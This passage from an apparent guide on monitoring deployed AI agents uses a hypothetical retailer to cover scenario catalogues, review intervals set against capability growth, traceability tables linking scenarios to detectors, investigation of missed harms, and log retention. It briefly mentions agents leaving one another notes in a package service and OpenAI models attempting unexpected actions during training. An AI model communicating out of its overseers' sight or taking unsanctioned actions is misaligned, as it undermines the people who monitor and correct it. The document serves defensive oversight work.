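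A board or senior leaders can appropriately decide whether to add a heading such as "harmful manipulation", but that process is far too slow for adding a scenario such as "agents leave one another notes in a package service". Companies therefore need a more detailed working catalogue beneath the framework, which the staff who run the monitors can edit on the day they learn something new.

### What a review interval means at the present pace

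METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In METR's older trend, from 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time at 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) between reviews *T* months apart.

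| Time between reviews | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 17 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |

At the middle rate, an agent that could do an hour's work at one yearly review could do a full working day's work at the next. The first agent might process a return, while the second could also claim the cost from the supplier, reorder stock and change the price, and nobody would have examined how those steps affect one another. Over five years, the chemical industry's review interval, the same rate would give 15 doublings, increasing the amount of work an agent could do by a factor of about 33,000. A forecast that far ahead is unreliable, but it is reason enough not to copy the five-year interval.

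METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that range, so the recent rate is uncertain. The tasks are also mostly technical and have a clear result, unlike much of a retailer's work. An eightfold longer horizon doesn't mean eight times as many missing scenarios. If the retailer keeps the same model all year, its agent's ability hardly changes until the day it switches, when it gains a year's progress at once. For a company like this, a review at every model change matters more than a shorter interval between scheduled reviews.

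More frequent reviews aren't always better. Under an earlier policy, Anthropic had to evaluate its models every three months, and it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, to avoid what Anthropic (2026) calls "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A simple calculation shows when this makes sense. If a gap appears at a random time and each review has a chance *q* of finding it, the average delay before somebody finds it is

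*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *q*)/*q*

If each review has a 50% chance (*q*) of finding a gap, six-monthly reviews find it after nine months on average. Quarterly reviews would take 4.5 months at the same *q*, but 13.5 months if they were so rushed that *q* fell to 20%. The formula assumes that reviews are independent, but a team that asks the same questions as last year will probably miss the same gaps, so the retailer should change some of the reviewers each time.

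### The traceability table

A review goes faster if staff can see what each monitor is for. A traceability table links every scenario in the catalogue to its telemetry, detector, latest test, triage category and owner. In October, the retailer's table might look like this.

| Scenario | Telemetry | Detector | Latest test | Triage category | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud by customers | Claims and refunds by account | Monthly limit | Passed in September | Suspected fraud | Fraud team |
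| Repeated payment after a lost confirmation | Purchase numbers, payment service's records | Refunds exceed price paid | Failed in October | Duplicate payment | Payments engineer |
| False statements of policy | Full replies, policy in force | None | None | Policy error | Customer-service manager |
| Disclosure of another customer's data | Identity of customer and of each account read | Rule that compares the two | Passed in March | Privacy | Nobody since August |
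| None | Number of actions in each session | More than 20 actions | None | None | Platform engineer |

Staff can find scenarios without working monitors by reading across the rows. The retailer never switched on its check of policy statements, and the refund rule has failed since the field was renamed. The privacy rule may still work, but its alerts go to the inbox of someone who has left. Staff can automate part of this review by running each row's test every night and confirming that an alert reaches a named person.

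The last row is an alert without a scenario. An engineer added it to control computing costs, and nobody has decided what harm it might indicate. It would be a mistake to delete it before somebody has looked at the sessions it flags. Some might be conversations in which a customer's AI assistant bargains with the agent for 40 turns and then accepts store credit. In that case, staff have found a missing scenario through the alert and can add a row for it.

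Like an audit of the catalogue's entries, the table can show only listed scenarios that have no detector and existing detectors that have no listed scenario. The discount-code scenario has neither an entry nor a detector, so it leaves no blank cell. Even a full table would therefore have only method completeness.

The table also needs upkeep. The rule that J. J. Keller reproduces requires operators to document how they resolve each finding, set a written schedule for the work and tell the employees it affects. The retailer could likewise give every blank cell a deadline and name the person who has to fill it.

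### After somebody finds a missing scenario

Suppose that in mid-October a clerk notices a customer who complained about a price cut, received a $15 discount code, spent it, and then returned the lamp for a full refund. The retailer can immediately suspend the codes to limit further losses. The clerk's manager then adds the scenario to the catalogue and gives it a row in the traceability table, even though most of the cells are still blank, because otherwise the only record of it may be a closed complaint.

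Next, staff search old records for purchases with both a spent code and a full refund. They find 320 cases, a loss of $4,800. The dates also matter because they help show the cause. If the first case came soon after the code tool went live on June 1, the tool probably created the scenario, and the review of that change missed it. Cases from before June would mean that staff had misunderstood the cause. OpenAI did a similar search when it reviewed past runs after the Hugging Face breach, looking for earlier examples of behaviour it had only just learned to recognise.

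Engineers can also use the old cases to build and test the detector, writing the rule from the June to August cases and testing it on those from September and October. They should include customers who spent a code and returned a different item, since the rule must not flag them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity from the July incident. Tests on old cases are biased, because staff find the cases by searching for a sign and then build a detector for the same sign. If some customers got free delivery instead of a code, both the search and the detector would miss them. Somebody should therefore also read a random sample of the compensation cases that the search did not return.

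The last step is to search for related omissions. In that example, staff can ask what else of value the agent gives customers, such as loyalty points or free delivery, and whether it takes these back after a return. They can re-examine the rest of the code tool, since one missed scenario suggests a hurried review. If the review missed the scenario because nobody from marketing took part, the same gap probably affects every other change that marketing requested.

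### Why short retention defeats the search

If the retailer deletes session records after 30 days, a search in mid-October reaches back only to mid-September. The codes had been in use for 137 days, so the search would find about 70 of the 320 cases, and staff would underestimate the loss by more than three quarters. They also couldn't tell when the cases began, which is the best clue to the cause, because the oldest surviving records would date from mid-September.

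A 30-day search of past records is more likely to miss rarer scenarios. If a harm occurs twice a month on average, the search has a 14% chance of finding no earlier case, and staff may conclude that the case they noticed was a one-off. A year's records would contain about 24 cases. If the harm occurs once every three months on average, a 30-day search would find no earlier case about 72% of the time.

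Organisations have good reasons to delete records: conversations contain personal information, privacy law limits how long a company may keep it, and deleted records can't be stolen. The retailer can reduce the conflict between these reasons and the need for old records by keeping some records longer than others. Purchase numbers, refund numbers, codes and the order of the agent's actions take up little space and reveal less about a customer than the full text does. Staff could keep these for two years and delete most of the text after two months.

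Keeping only selected fields works for the discount codes but not for every missing scenario, because whoever chooses the fields has to guess what a future search will need. Bad advice, for instance, appears only in the text of the conversation. A random 1% sample of full conversations, with names removed, would preserve about five examples of a harm that occurred 500 times, but probably none of a harm that occurred ten times.

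AI developers are also dealing with data retention. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that it had completed an internal study of how changing its data retention could improve its safeguards. In its policy, the company also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and concerning behaviour. In the chemical industry, OSHA requires employers to keep hazard analyses and their revalidations for the life of the process, and incident reports for five years. These records are documents rather than telemetry, but they let a later team see what earlier reviewers considered.

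The retailer can set its minimum retention period by working out how long a harm could go unnoticed. If the yearly audit is the slowest way to discover a harm, it has to keep records for at least a year plus the weeks the auditors need to finish.
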